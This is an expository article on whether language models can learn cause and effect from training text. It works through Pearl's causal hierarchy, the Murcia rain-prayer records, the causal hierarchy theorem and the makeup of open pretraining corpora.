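# Text corpora as records of interventions, experiments and their outcomes

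## The claim that language models only observe, and the reply that text records actions

A language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text from a corpus of web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and conversations. In much of this text, people describe what they did and what happened next. For example, a doctor reports a trial, a programmer explains which change stopped a crash, or a cook warns against opening the oven early. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn about cause and effect from such text. According to a long-standing objection, predicting a fixed body of text is passive observation, so a model can learn which things go together but not what happens when someone acts. The reply is that the corpus contains the results of other people's actions, so a model can learn from them at second hand.

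The objection is aimed at pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In this stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next would have been a little more probable, and repeats this step across the whole corpus. The model cannot influence what it reads, question an author, or try something different and see what changes. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then usually train it on example answers to instructions, and after that with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers or actions, a person or a program scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more probable.

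### Praying for rain in Murcia

The Catholic church in Murcia, a dry city in southern Spain, has offered prayers for rain since at least the fourteenth century. *Praying for Rain* (Espín-Sánchez, Gil-Guirado and Ryan, 2023) compares the church's records of these prayers from 1600 to 1836 with the minutes of the town council, which noted heavy rainfalls and were kept independently of the church. When the church had prayed within the past month, the chance of a notable rainfall on a given day was 0.144 percentage points higher, a 71 percent increase over the average daily chance of 0.203 percent. The comparison controls for the month of the year, so the seasons alone do not explain the increase.

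The weather explains the correlation between prayer and rain. Modern records from Murcia show that the chance of rain falls for about two months after the last rainfall, then rises to roughly double its low point late in a long dry spell. The church began praying during droughts and continued, with increasing ceremony, until it rained. In January 1782 the council asked for prayers because drought was harming the crops and fouling the water. The church took a collection, held three days of masses and led a procession through the streets on 3 February, and it rained on 13 February. The long dry spell had both prompted the prayers and made rain more likely. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. It makes two things correlate even if neither affects the other.

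Rain is more likely after the church of Murcia holds a procession to pray for it, but arranging a procession does not make rain more likely. P(rain | prayer) is the probability of rain given that one observes the church praying. P(rain | do(prayer)) is the probability of rain if someone intervenes, setting the prayer from outside so that its usual causes (here, drought) no longer decide whether it happens. The church records are observational data because nobody was setting the prayers to find out their effect.

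Some invented round numbers show how far the two can differ. Suppose that one day in five falls late in a drought, that the chance of rain is 4 percent on those days and 2 percent on all others, that prayer has no effect, and that three quarters of all prayers fall late in a drought. Then P(rain | prayer) is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2, or 3.5 percent. Now let a coin decide when the church prays. Days with prayer become an ordinary mixture of days, only a fifth of them late in a drought, and P(rain | do(prayer)) is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.4 percent, exactly the chance on an average day. In general, with x for the action, y for the outcome and z for the confounder:

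P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

The sums run over the values of z, and the two lines differ only in how they weight those values. An analyst can compute the second from observational data, but only with a record of z and prior knowledge that z is the only common cause. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives this formula and adds that, in such a case, no pattern in the data could confirm or refute the assumption behind it.

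Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, built much of this notation. He sorts questions into three levels, the causal hierarchy or "ladder of causation":

| Level | Expression | A question about Murcia |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | P(y \| x) | The church is praying. How likely is rain? |
| Intervention (doing) | P(y \| do(x)) | How likely is rain if a coin toss sends the procession out? |
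| Counterfactual (imagining) | P(y<sub>x</sub> \| x′, y′) | It rained in February 1782 after the procession. Would it have rained without one? |

The last expression is the probability that the outcome would have been y had the action been x, given that the action was actually x′ and the outcome y′. Pearl's rule is that answering a question on one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Even a perfect experiment leaves counterfactual questions unanswered, since nobody can rerun the same weeks for patients who received a drug, this time without it.

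### The case against learning causes from prediction

Pearl concluded from the hierarchy that observation alone cannot yield interventional probabilities, "regardless of how big the data". He argued that changing the training objective does not help, because a system that optimises any property of the observed data, without reference to anything outside the data, stays on the level of association. His example is predicting what will happen if a shop doubles a price. Past sales records are not enough, because earlier price rises happened under different market conditions and customers may respond differently this time. In the same year, Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie presented the argument to a general audience in *The Book of Why*. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still uses the classification. It places supervised and unsupervised learning on the first level, and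 its example of the second is the multi-armed bandit, a program that tries out options and learns from the reward each one produces.

The philosopher Justin Tiehen applies the objection to language models in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026). He argues that a model that writes fluent text has learned conditional probabilities about how text continues, and that these belong on the first level. He too uses the Murcia example. The correlation between prayer and rain fits a world in which prayer brings rain and one in which drought leads to both, and no amount of the same correlational data can show which is right. To choose between them, a person or a machine must start with some causal assumptions that did not come from the data, and in Tiehen's view ordinary language models start with none.

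The difficulty grows when developers use a predictor as an agent. Leon Lang wrote in *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* that pretraining fits P(X | Y) on a static dataset, whereas a model that interacts with users and the world has to predict the consequences of its own actions, P(X | do(A)). He connected this with causal confusion, in which a model mistakes a sign of an outcome for a means of producing it. Causal confusion has served as an argument against the scaling hypothesis, the view that more data, more computing power and larger models, with the same simple prediction objective, will carry AI most of the way to general competence.

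Imagine a model trained on records of prayers and rain from many places, with no mention of how long each dry spell had lasted. Prayer is a useful sign of rain in Murcia, so the model will learn to rely on it. The sign would be worthless on the Japanese island of Hokkaido, where Espín-Sánchez and colleagues estimate that the chance of rain stays about the same however long the weather has been dry. The model learns an average from the pooled records that is right for neither place, and more records from the same pool only make its estimate of that average more precise. Labeling the records with the place or the length of the dry spell would correct the forecasts. But suppose the model then starts ordering processions on days of its own choosing. These prayers would no longer follow drought, so they would no longer be a sign of rain. The model's own decisions would have taken it outside the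 conditions in which it learned, and no forecast error during training would have revealed the problem.

This statistical objection matters to discussions of AI risk because persuading someone, running a laboratory and breaking into a computer network all depend on knowing what follows from doing one thing instead of another. If the objection holds, a model trained only to predict text would talk well about such projects but carry them out badly, which would limit both its usefulness and the harm it could do by planning. The model would still not necessarily be safe, because if it had learned to aim at some correlate of its intended goal, it might pursue that correlate skillfully. Its abilities would also be harder to forecast, since a modest amount of later training might clear up its confusion about cause and effect and suddenly make it more competent. If the objection fails, the model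 acquires much of the knowledge needed for acting during pretraining, before anyone has trained it to act.

### Other people's actions, in writing

One reply is that a large enough model will find the true causal structure anyway, because in the long run that structure is the most compact way to predict everything at once. This may be true, but it is a conjecture about how training behaves. A better reply, which doesn't depend on that conjecture, is that the data include records of actions. The forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* lists three ways a learner could get causal information: the data may contain "information-decision-action-outcome units generated by agents", the learner may act for itself and take account of having done so, or the data may describe causality in the abstract. A text corpus contains many recorded actions and many abstract descriptions of causality,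 so a model that only observes text still observes reports of interventions. For example, when a model predicts the results paragraph of a medical trial, the correct words depend on what a treatment did to patients who were randomly assigned to receive it.

A text that says what someone did and what happened afterwards can be called an intervention record. The Murcia minutes of 1782 are one in this everyday sense, since the church acted and rain followed. They do not record an intervention in Pearl's sense, because the drought determined when the church acted. A reader who concluded from them that processions bring rain would be making a mistake that the people of Murcia were encouraged to make. Espín-Sánchez and colleagues point out that if a church always prays during long droughts, no one ever sees a long drought without prayer. The belief survived the end of the tithe. In March 2022,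 people in Murcia carried four sacred images through the streets, two weeks of heavy rain began some days later, and a Twitter user said that this was to be expected.

So a corpus can contain explicit causal claims that are false, but it can also contain information that a table of dates leaves out. The council's request of 1782 gave drought as its reason, and so recorded the confounder. The study that explains the correlation is also text, and a model trained on it doesn't need to infer the role of drought from the dates. Tiehen's argument about underdetermination is sound for a learner that receives only the correlation between prayer and rain, but language models receive that correlation, if at all, along with other people's explanations.

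A simpler argument for the reply is that most people who know some science learned it from books and papers and have never run a controlled trial. Training text contains many statements about particular causes (the moon's pull causes tides, microbes cause mould), along with general lessons, such as that correlation does not establish causation. If reading about these things can give a person causal knowledge, it is hard to see why it should be worthless to a model.

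Defenders of the objection reply that people don't start learning from text alone. Babies drop things, push things and test how their parents react, so they have a sense of cause and effect long before they can read. This difference is real, though it may matter less than it first seems to. Dropping a spoon teaches elementary physics, but not how to work out the causal relations among three variables that are linked only by probabilities. People without training constantly get such problems wrong. The methods for solving them took centuries to develop, and students now learn them largely by reading.

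A more thorough answer separates what a model says from how it arrives there. A model trained on human discussion of causes will quite plausibly reproduce that discussion, and doing so plausibly takes some causal reasoning. It is more doubtful that the model does this robustly when the wording and subject are unfamiliar, and more doubtful still that it uses stated causal knowledge when it is not being asked about causes, for example when choosing an action. A model might explain confounding correctly and then be misled by a confounder in its next decision. Much of the disagreement is about when a model comes to use a statement it has read, which only experiments can settle.

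### How far Pearl moved

In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl whether AI programs were still on the first rung of the ladder, as the two had argued in their book. Pearl answered that this had changed. He said the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text may contain information from levels two and three. He said he had to reconsider his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal queries, because he had overlooked the possibility that the training text would itself contain causal information that a program could cite.

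Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from *The Book of Why*. In the puzzle, a captain signals, two riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held back. ChatGPT first remarked on the dangers of shooting people. After some prompting, it answered that the prisoner would still be dead because the second rifleman would still have fired, and Pearl marked this answer A+. The exchange is weak evidence of reasoning because Pearl guided the program towards the answer, and because recall would explain its success equally well, since the puzzle and its solution had been published five years earlier.

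Pearl's concession does not affect the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that observational data generally leave interventional questions open. His point is that a corpus of text is not observational data of the kind the theorem describes. He also had reservations, telling Mackenzie that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own into which it can fit new knowledge. A user who gave it a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure as the firing squad would have to prompt it again from scratch, he said, because "it won't generalize." He compared its situation to learning from teachers who cannot experiment and who themselves learned from teachers who learned from books. He agreed that one can learn a lot that way, but said people also have an inborn causal template, which they keep updating. Tiehen cites this interview as evidence that Pearl extends his limit to language models.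 The reservations support that reading, but Tiehen leaves out the concession.

Pearl held much the same position in January 2026. On a podcast with Harris (2026), *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, he said that language models summarise world models that people have written down, rather than discovering them from data. Hospital data, for example, reaches them as interpretations written by physicians who already have a model of the disease. He did not expect scaling to overcome this. This claim is narrower than his 2018 one, since he grants that a language model can answer causal questions and denies only that it could have found the answers from raw measurements. On this reading, the quality of a model's causal knowledge depends on the quality of what people wrote down. The complaint that it "won't generalize" is a prediction about the behaviour of a 2023 chatbot, and it can be tested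 on later models.

### Reinforcement learning as a rival explanation

Reinforcement learning complicates any such test. The models people use today have had it as well as pretraining, and it lets a model make interventions of its own. Pearl placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A program that plays many games of chess learns which of two moves wins more often by making them, but by his account it learns nothing about a third move it has never tried, or about doing two things together that it has only done separately. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a founder of the company Safe Superintelligence, said companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. He was repeating what people say on Twitter, so the comparison is hearsay, but reinforcement learning would matter here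 even if the two used roughly equal amounts.

When a current model repairs a program or plans an experiment well, its success does not show that it learned the effects of actions from text. It may have learned them from its own attempts during later training, or it may have learned from text what to try and from practice which attempts work. Base models give cleaner evidence because they are tested before that later training. Small training runs in which the experimenters write the corpus themselves give even cleaner evidence, because the experimenters know exactly which actions and outcomes it records.

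## Which kinds of writing record an action and its outcome

The text that large models train on doesn't come with a list of the actions it describes. Some appear in reports of controlled clinical trials and others in a single line on a forum. A reader can learn far more about cause and effect from the trials.

### The parts of a full record

To work out from a text what an action does, a reader needs to know what the person did and what happened next. The reader also needs to know why the person acted, because the reason can reveal a confounder, as the council's mention of drought did in Murcia. Comparable cases without the action help show what to expect if nobody acts. The setting helps the reader judge where the result might hold again, and knowing how often the same action failed helps them judge how far to trust the reported successes.

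Few kinds of writing supply all of this. The table describes a typical example of each kind, and individual texts vary.

| Kind of writing | Action | Reason for acting | Comparison | Outcome | Setting | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Detailed | Chance | Control group | Measured | Detailed | Included in the totals |
| Laboratory report | Detailed | Experimenter's choice | Control sample | Measured | Detailed | Failed attempts often missing |
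| Policy evaluation or natural experiment | Clear | Discussed at length | Untreated places or periods | Measured | Detailed | Sometimes |
| How-to instructions | Detailed | The reader's goal | None | Promised | Partial | A few warnings |
| Incident report | Detailed | Often | Seldom | Detailed | Detailed | The subject of the report |
| First-person testimony | Brief | Sometimes | The writer's earlier state | Informal | Patchy | Seldom |
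| Bare causal statement | Named, if there is one | None | None | Named | Seldom | None |

Economists can seldom assign a policy at random, so they often look for a natural experiment, in which an outside event, such as a new law, affects some people and leaves similar people alone. *Causal Claims in Economics* (Garg and Fetzer, 2025) describes a study of Indian firms after a cut in tariffs on imported inputs. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. The method works only if the two groups' outcomes would otherwise have changed in parallel, so authors spend many pages defending that assumption. Papers of this kind have a regular enough structure for a program to extract their main parts. *EconCausal* (2025), a test of language models' economic reasoning, reduces each one to a treatment, an outcome,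 the direction of the effect, a paragraph of context and the method behind the causal claim. The direction can be "None", so policies with no significant effect stay in the data.

Incident reports have a different weakness, which is that they omit the times when the same action did no harm. An engineer's account of a power cut may list every switch that someone threw, with when and why, but it leaves out the hundreds of evenings when someone threw the same switches and the lights stayed on. Readers can learn from such a report that an action can cause harm, but they can't reliably estimate how often it does.

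A bare causal statement gives the reader almost nothing to check. *Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* (Hagen, Allein and Potthast, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance report which states that motor overheating causes pump failure. If another engineer denies it, the sentence alone does not help anyone decide who is right. Short statements also lose their conditions. A headline in the same paper reports that eating peanuts in infancy may prevent peanut allergy, which would be dangerous advice without the words "in infancy". A bare statement may still rest on excellent evidence, but its wording does not show this. "Smoking causes lung cancer" sums up decades of research, yet it has the same grammatical form as "vaccines cause autism".

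### Three sentences about ginger broth

Some research on language models uses the word "intervention" more loosely than Pearl does. In *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) use it for an action introduced into a written situation, and note that this differs from manipulating the process that generates the data. Many reported actions, like the prayers in Murcia, are not interventions in Pearl's sense. Three invented examples show why the distinction matters.

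The first is a forum post: "After a week in bed with flu I finally felt up to making ginger broth, and the next day I was back at work." The writer made the broth because they were already recovering, and they would have returned to work anyway. Suppose that a fifth of flu patients are recovering on any given day, that 60 percent of these return to work the next day against 10 percent of the rest, and that broth has no effect. If four in five broth makers are already recovering, half of all broth makers will be back at work the next day (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10). If patients drank broth regardless of how they felt, only 20 percent would be (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10). Someone who read ten thousand honest posts like this one would expect 50 percent, which is a correct forecast for people who choose to make broth but doesn't help anyone decide whether to make it. An attentive reader could allow for the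 confounder here because the writer mentions that they "finally felt up to" making broth, but many posts would leave this out.

The second is the summary of a trial: "We randomly assigned 400 adults with flu to ginger broth or hot water. The next day, 41 of 200 in the broth group and 40 of 200 in the water group were back at work." Chance decided who received the broth, so people who were already recovering should make up about a fifth of each group. The difference between the groups therefore estimates the effect of the broth, and a difference of one patient could easily be due to chance. The totals also include the 159 people who were given broth and stayed at home, few of whom would have written a positive post about it. Randomisation doesn't control who drinks the broth, so if half the patients threw it away, the trial measured the effect of being given broth rather than of drinking it.

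The third comes from a recipe site: "Simmer sliced ginger for twenty minutes, drink a cup every four hours, and you'll be over your flu in two days." This describes the action more precisely than the other two, and a reader could carry it out at once, but it doesn't report that anyone has done so. The author only predicts the outcome, and may have tested the remedy every winter or copied it from another site.

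Instructions deserve much more trust when the result they promise rarely happens on its own. A bread recipe has no control group and hardly needs one, because flour and water left alone do not turn into a loaf. Cooks would also discover a bad recipe within hours and complain in the comments. Similarly, someone who writes that a new washer stopped a tap dripping, or that changing one line stopped a program crashing, is probably right about the cause, since taps and programs seldom repair themselves. But flu goes away by itself, so a promise of recovery usually comes true even when the remedy is worthless. Reported actions differ most from true interventions when they concern things that change a lot on their own, such as illness, mood, the weather and the economy.

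### What training corpora contain

Most leading AI companies say little about their training data, so the best figures come from open projects. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and their main pretraining corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, which contains 5.93 trillion tokens. Ordinary web pages make up 76.1 percent of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6 percent, computer code 6.9 percent, mathematical web pages 2.6 percent, arXiv preprints 0.9 percent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 percent.

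The academic share has grown quickly. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the corpus for the previous generation of these models, in which academic papers made up about 2 percent of 3.9 trillion tokens. The increase comes mainly from a new collection of PDFs, some of which are probably not research. *olmOCR* (2025), which presents the software that turned the PDFs into text, estimates from 707 sampled pages that about 60 percent of the pages in a large collection of web PDFs were academic.

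It is less clear how many web pages record an action and its outcome. The Olmo 3 developers sorted theirs by topic, not format, so a page about health could be a trial report, a patient's diary or an advertisement for vitamins. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted pages by format in *Organize the Web*. They had a large language model label sample pages, trained a small classifier to imitate the labels, and ran it over a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens. They then looked at how two common quality filters change the mixture. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and the DCLM project's filter favours pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

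| Format | Share of the web corpus (%) | After the FineWeb-Edu filter (%) | After the DCLM filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Tutorials, including recipes | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

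Before filtering, personal blogs outweigh academic writing by more than eight to one. The educational filter cuts that ratio to below two to one and removes almost all user reviews, in which customers report what happened when they used a product. The DCLM filter keeps more comment sections and triples the share of question-and-answer forums. A developer who picks a filter to raise test scores is also setting the ratio of testimony to research papers in the training data, probably without thinking of it that way. The Olmo 3 developers built their own quality classifier on the DCLM pattern, so their corpus may also have a larger share of forum text.

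The Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, has a very different balance. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) reports 6.3 million research papers, another 4.1 million articles from the medical archive PubMed Central, and 33.4 million question threads from the Stack Exchange forums. Medicine is the most common field among the 6.3 million papers, accounting for 2.4 million. After filtering and reweighting, the full set of research papers makes up 27.4 percent of the training mixture, PubMed Central 3.7 percent, Stack Exchange 13.5 percent, and the recipe site Foodista 0.012 percent.

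This balance seems to affect what models learn. Kandpal and colleagues trained small models of identical design on several corpora. The one trained on their mixture did about as well on exam-style science questions as one trained on FineWeb, a large filtered web corpus. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense (39.9 percent against 48.2), and on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about ordinary objects (65.8 against 73.4). Kandpal and colleagues suspect that their corpus has too few blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture of formats that would most improve scores on particular tests. For HellaSwag, their method raised tutorials from 3.6 to 20.2 percent of the text. For MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it raised academic writing from 2.7 to 16.8 percent. These tests do not isolate causal knowledge, and the corpora differ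 in many other ways. Still, the results fit the idea that a model learns how to handle ordinary objects largely from people explaining how to do things, even though instructions look weak as evidence.

### Counting causal claims

CauseNet, the best known collection of causal claims extracted from the web, contains 11.6 million relations of the form "A causes B". Its makers found them by searching for sentence patterns built on words such as "cause" and "due to". *Causal Question Answering with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a smaller and cleaner version, with 197,806 relations among 80,223 concepts and a precision of 96 percent in a manual check. That figure measures how accurately the program read the text, not whether the claims are true. As Hagen and colleagues point out, CauseNet includes the false claims that vaccines cause autism and that sugar makes children hyperactive.

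Larger totals are even harder to interpret. The Cause Effect Graph has 89.1 million relations, but its extraction method is crude. *Guided Generation of Cause and Effect* (2021) gives the example of a sentence about a storm that caused a tremendous amount of damage on the landing beaches. The program links "storm" not only to "damage" but also to "tremendous" and "beach". The size of such a graph depends at least as much on the extraction method as on how much causal knowledge the web contains.

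Neither collection includes denials, meaning claims that one thing does not cause another. Hagen and colleagues built one that does, from 807,335 titles posted to r/science, a Reddit forum for discussing research. They extracted 198,641 claims, of which 4.3 percent are denials. The share ranges from 2.2 percent in biochemistry and genetics to 8.4 percent in economics and finance. For 143 pairs of events, the collection contains both a causal claim and a denial. Hagen and colleagues stress that none of the extracted claims establishes a causal relationship, since a title can omit the population, the conditions and the method. Denials may be rare partly because of how people write. Zhao and colleagues observe that writers mark causal links with words like "therefore" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated. Another reason may be that some negative results go unpublished.

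Garg and Fetzer come closest to measuring how many written claims rest on an intervention or a natural experiment. They had a language model read the first 30 pages of 44,852 economics working papers from 1980 to 2023 and list each relationship the authors stated, along with the evidence for it. They ran the model nine times on each paper and kept the relationships that appeared in at least four runs. They counted a relationship as causal only if it rested on a randomised trial or on one of several methods for exploiting natural experiments, including difference-in-differences. By this standard, 23.8 percent of the relationships were causal. The others rested on theory, description or correlation.

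The average share per paper rose from 7.7 percent in 1990 to 31.7 percent in 2020. Since 2000 it has averaged 41.9 percent in health economics and 12.9 percent in macroeconomics, where researchers rarely have a second economy for comparison. Randomised trials account for only part of the rise. They appeared in 0.8 percent of papers in 2000 and 8.0 percent in 2023, while 20.3 percent of papers in 2023 used difference-in-differences. Garg and Fetzer did not judge whether any claim was true, and a natural experiment can give a wrong answer if its assumptions are wrong. Although economists have argued for decades about how to tell causes from correlations, most of the relationships in their papers are not supported by such a design. The proportion that are is probably much lower on ordinary web pages.

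None of these figures gives the share of a training corpus that consists of intervention records. The share can't be worked out from the format figures, because a blog post may describe a failed home repair in one paragraph and a holiday in the next ten. Researchers sometimes write as if the share were known. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, train a language model to choose experiments, and justify this by saying that "the pretraining corpus is largely about causal claims". They give no count, and a causal claim need not record an action.

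Even if only one percent of Dolma 3 Mix recorded actions and their outcomes, that would be 59 billion tokens, more than twenty times the corpus's allotment of Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Someone could measure the actual share by adapting the method of Wettig and colleagues. A large model would label sample passages for the action, the reason, the comparison and the outcome, and a small classifier would then apply those labels to the whole corpus. The most useful number would be the share of records that include a reason or a comparison, because without either, a reader has to guess whether the action made a difference.

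## What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out and what a written report changes

Pearl argued that observation alone cannot show what would happen if someone acted. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) turned this argument into a theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Their proof shows what observational data leave undetermined, and therefore what a written report would have to supply.

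### A world written as equations

The theorem concerns structural causal models. Such a model contains background variables, U, whose values come from outside the model, and the variables of interest, V. Each variable in V has a function that computes its value from some of the other variables (its parents) and some of the background variables:

v<sub>i</sub> ← f<sub>i</sub>(pa<sub>i</sub>, u<sub>i</sub>)

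The model also needs a probability distribution over the background variables, which covers everything the model leaves to chance. The arrow has a direction, in that changing a parent can change v<sub>i</sub> but changing v<sub>i</sub> from outside does not affect its parents.

In each run of the model, chance picks the background values and the functions determine the rest. P(y | x) is the probability of y among the runs in which X comes out as x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y across all runs after the function for X is replaced with the constant x and the other functions are left alone. A counterfactual uses both versions of the model. The original version is used to find which background values fit what actually happened, and the altered version is used to find what those same values would have produced.

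In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and the resistance usually gives them high blood pressure. Doctors prescribe a drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all others who take it die. Hospital records would show that 74 percent of treated patients survive, against 32 percent of untreated ones. Yet if everyone took the drug, only 25 percent would survive, and if nobody did, 40 percent would. About 2 percent of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. One set of equations yields all of these figures, but someone with only the hospital records could calculate just the 74 and 32 percent survival rates.

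### The theorem

The three levels of the causal hierarchy are observations, interventions and counterfactuals. A level "collapses" to the one below it if any structural causal models that give the same probabilities at the lower level must also give the same probabilities at the higher one. If level two collapsed to level one, correlations would be enough to answer every question about the effects of acting. Informally, the causal hierarchy theorem is that for almost any structural causal model, neither level two nor level three collapses to the level below.

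The formal version makes "almost any" precise. It covers all models over a fixed, finite set of variables in which no variable affects itself through a loop. Each model is a point in a space, and models that agree on every counterfactual probability share a point. The points at which any collapse occurs have Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure generalizes length, area and volume. A line across a dartboard has no area, so a dart thrown at random has no chance of landing exactly on it. Pearl's rule that a question needs information from its own level or a higher one follows as a corollary.

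The result is even stronger between levels one and two, where a collapse never happens. For any model in which one observed variable affects another, there is a second model in which a single background variable sets all the observed variables directly, with probabilities chosen to reproduce the original data. Observational data cannot distinguish the two models. But in the second model no observed variable affects any other, so setting one from outside leaves the rest unchanged.

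If no variable affects another in the original model, the proof instead adds an effect that ordinary conditions hide. For example, half of all patients might choose a treatment, and half of those who take it and half of those who don't might recover. Treatment and recovery would look unrelated. But the treatment might cure exactly those patients who neither take it nor recover, a quarter of the total. Giving it to everyone would then raise the recovery rate from a half to three quarters, and no amount of watching patients choose for themselves would reveal this.

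Bareinboim and colleagues caution that the theorem does not rule out causal inference from observational data. Adjusting for drought in Murcia works if drought is the only common cause. Researchers can also recover parts of the causal structure from observational data by assuming faithfulness, which means that variables look independent because of how they are connected, not because two effects happen to cancel out. The theorem shows that some such assumption must come from outside the observations.

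### Two worlds and a report

A small example shows what a piece of writing can add. X and Y can each be 0 or 1.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| What decides X | A fair coin | A hidden fair coin U, which X always matches |
| What decides Y | Y copies X with probability 0.8 | Y copies U with probability 0.8 |
| P(Y=1 \| X=1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

World B is an example of the construction in the proof. A table of a billion observed pairs would look the same in both worlds. But setting X by hand in world B breaks X's link to the hidden coin, while Y still follows the coin.

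Now suppose someone writes "X works", which people write with probability 0.9 in world A and 0.3 in world B. A reader who began with even odds should multiply them by 0.9/0.3, which makes world A three times as likely as world B. The reader's estimate of P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) rises from 0.65 to 0.725. A second, independent report multiplies the odds by three again, to 9 to 1, and the estimate rises to 0.77. If the second text is a copy of the first, it adds nothing, because someone would have copied the first report just as readily in either world.

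Figures like 0.9 and 0.3 could arise if the writer had experimented. Suppose the writer sets X to 1 nine times and writes "X works" if Y is 1 at least six times. The probability of that report is about 0.91 in world A and 0.25 in world B. An equally honest and careful writer who applies the same rule to nine cases in which X merely happened to be 1 will write "X works" with probability about 0.91 in both worlds, so the report doesn't change the reader's odds. A text can help a reader distinguish the worlds only if its author, or someone the author relied on, had information beyond the correlation.

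None of this contradicts the theorem, which holds for whatever variables someone has measured. The table of pairs records only X and Y, while a corpus also records what people wrote, which can depend on what happened when somebody set X.

The theorem applies to this larger set of variables too. Imagine a world C where the hidden coin decides everything as in world B, but sellers of X write "X works" with probability 0.9. A reader who sees only pairs and reports can't distinguish world C from world A. To rule out world C, the reader has to make a causal assumption about why people write what they do. Cooper and Velasquez rely on such an assumption when they argue that the wording of scientific text tracks real causal structure because its writers understand that structure, but many of the writers in Murcia did not understand it.

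The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" therefore still holds, but written reports change the kind of assumption a reader needs. Someone who reads about a thousand drugs needs some assumption about how far to trust trial reports, advertisements and patients' stories, but not a separate theory of each drug. The same assumption can be used for many questions.

### Causal facts as data

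In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) describe text as a "loop hole" in the theorem because the observed data can contain the causal assumptions that the theorem requires. People can learn that air gets colder with altitude by fitting a model to measurements from many cities and mountains, or by reading it in an encyclopedia.

To make this exact, Zečević and colleagues call one structural causal model "meta" with respect to another if observing the first is enough to answer questions about interventions in the second. Their example starts from a published correlation of 0.79 between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates, with national wealth as the likely common cause. In a simplified version, a fair coin decides whether a country is rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if a second coin lands heads, and has many laureates if a third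 does. A poor country eats little chocolate and has few laureates. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate then have many laureates, compared with a quarter of all countries. The meta model has only one variable, whose value is a diagram of what affects what. Anyone who sees the diagram can tell that chocolate doesn't affect laureates, so making a country eat more chocolate would leave its chance of having many laureates at a quarter.

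The example proves that meta models exist, but the difficult part is getting a correct diagram, and here the diagram is correct by construction. Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees an arbitrary text is true. A real corpus describes many causal diagrams, and some are wrong, such as one with an arrow from chocolate consumption to Nobel prizes.

Zečević and colleagues then conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact appeared in its training text and giving that answer minimises the training error. On this view, which they call the correlation of causal facts, the model recites facts from its training text. The conjecture also predicts that the model will be wrong when a false answer best fits that text. They concede that proving the conjecture would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the corpus and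 showing that those facts are the best answers by the measure used in training. They regard both steps as practically infeasible.

The conjecture is stronger than the definition behind it. A corpus could supply the premises for an answer that nobody has written down, such as the effect of a drug in a town where no one has tried it. A model that worked out the answer would be using causal facts from text rather than reciting it. Researchers can test for this by asking questions whose answers are not in the text. Zečević and colleagues also write that a model counts as causal for a given question if it can give the right interventional answer, wherever the fact came from. By that standard, a model that recites correctly is causal for the questions it can answer, so their claim that language models "cannot be causal" must mean that the models lack a general ability to answer interventional questions.

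### Seeing the word "cause"

Tiehen, in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, finds the same gap in the argument in fewer steps. Pearl's test is to tell a machine a simple story, such as the one about the firing squad, and ask it questions about causes. Pearl had used his hierarchy to argue that a deep learning system trained on observations would never pass. Tiehen replies that although causes are unobservable, a model can see the words "cause" and "would have" in its training text just as it can see the word "red". It can therefore learn the probability that a text about a firing squad goes on to state a particular counterfactual. This is an ordinary conditional probability on level one, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the model will get it wrong.

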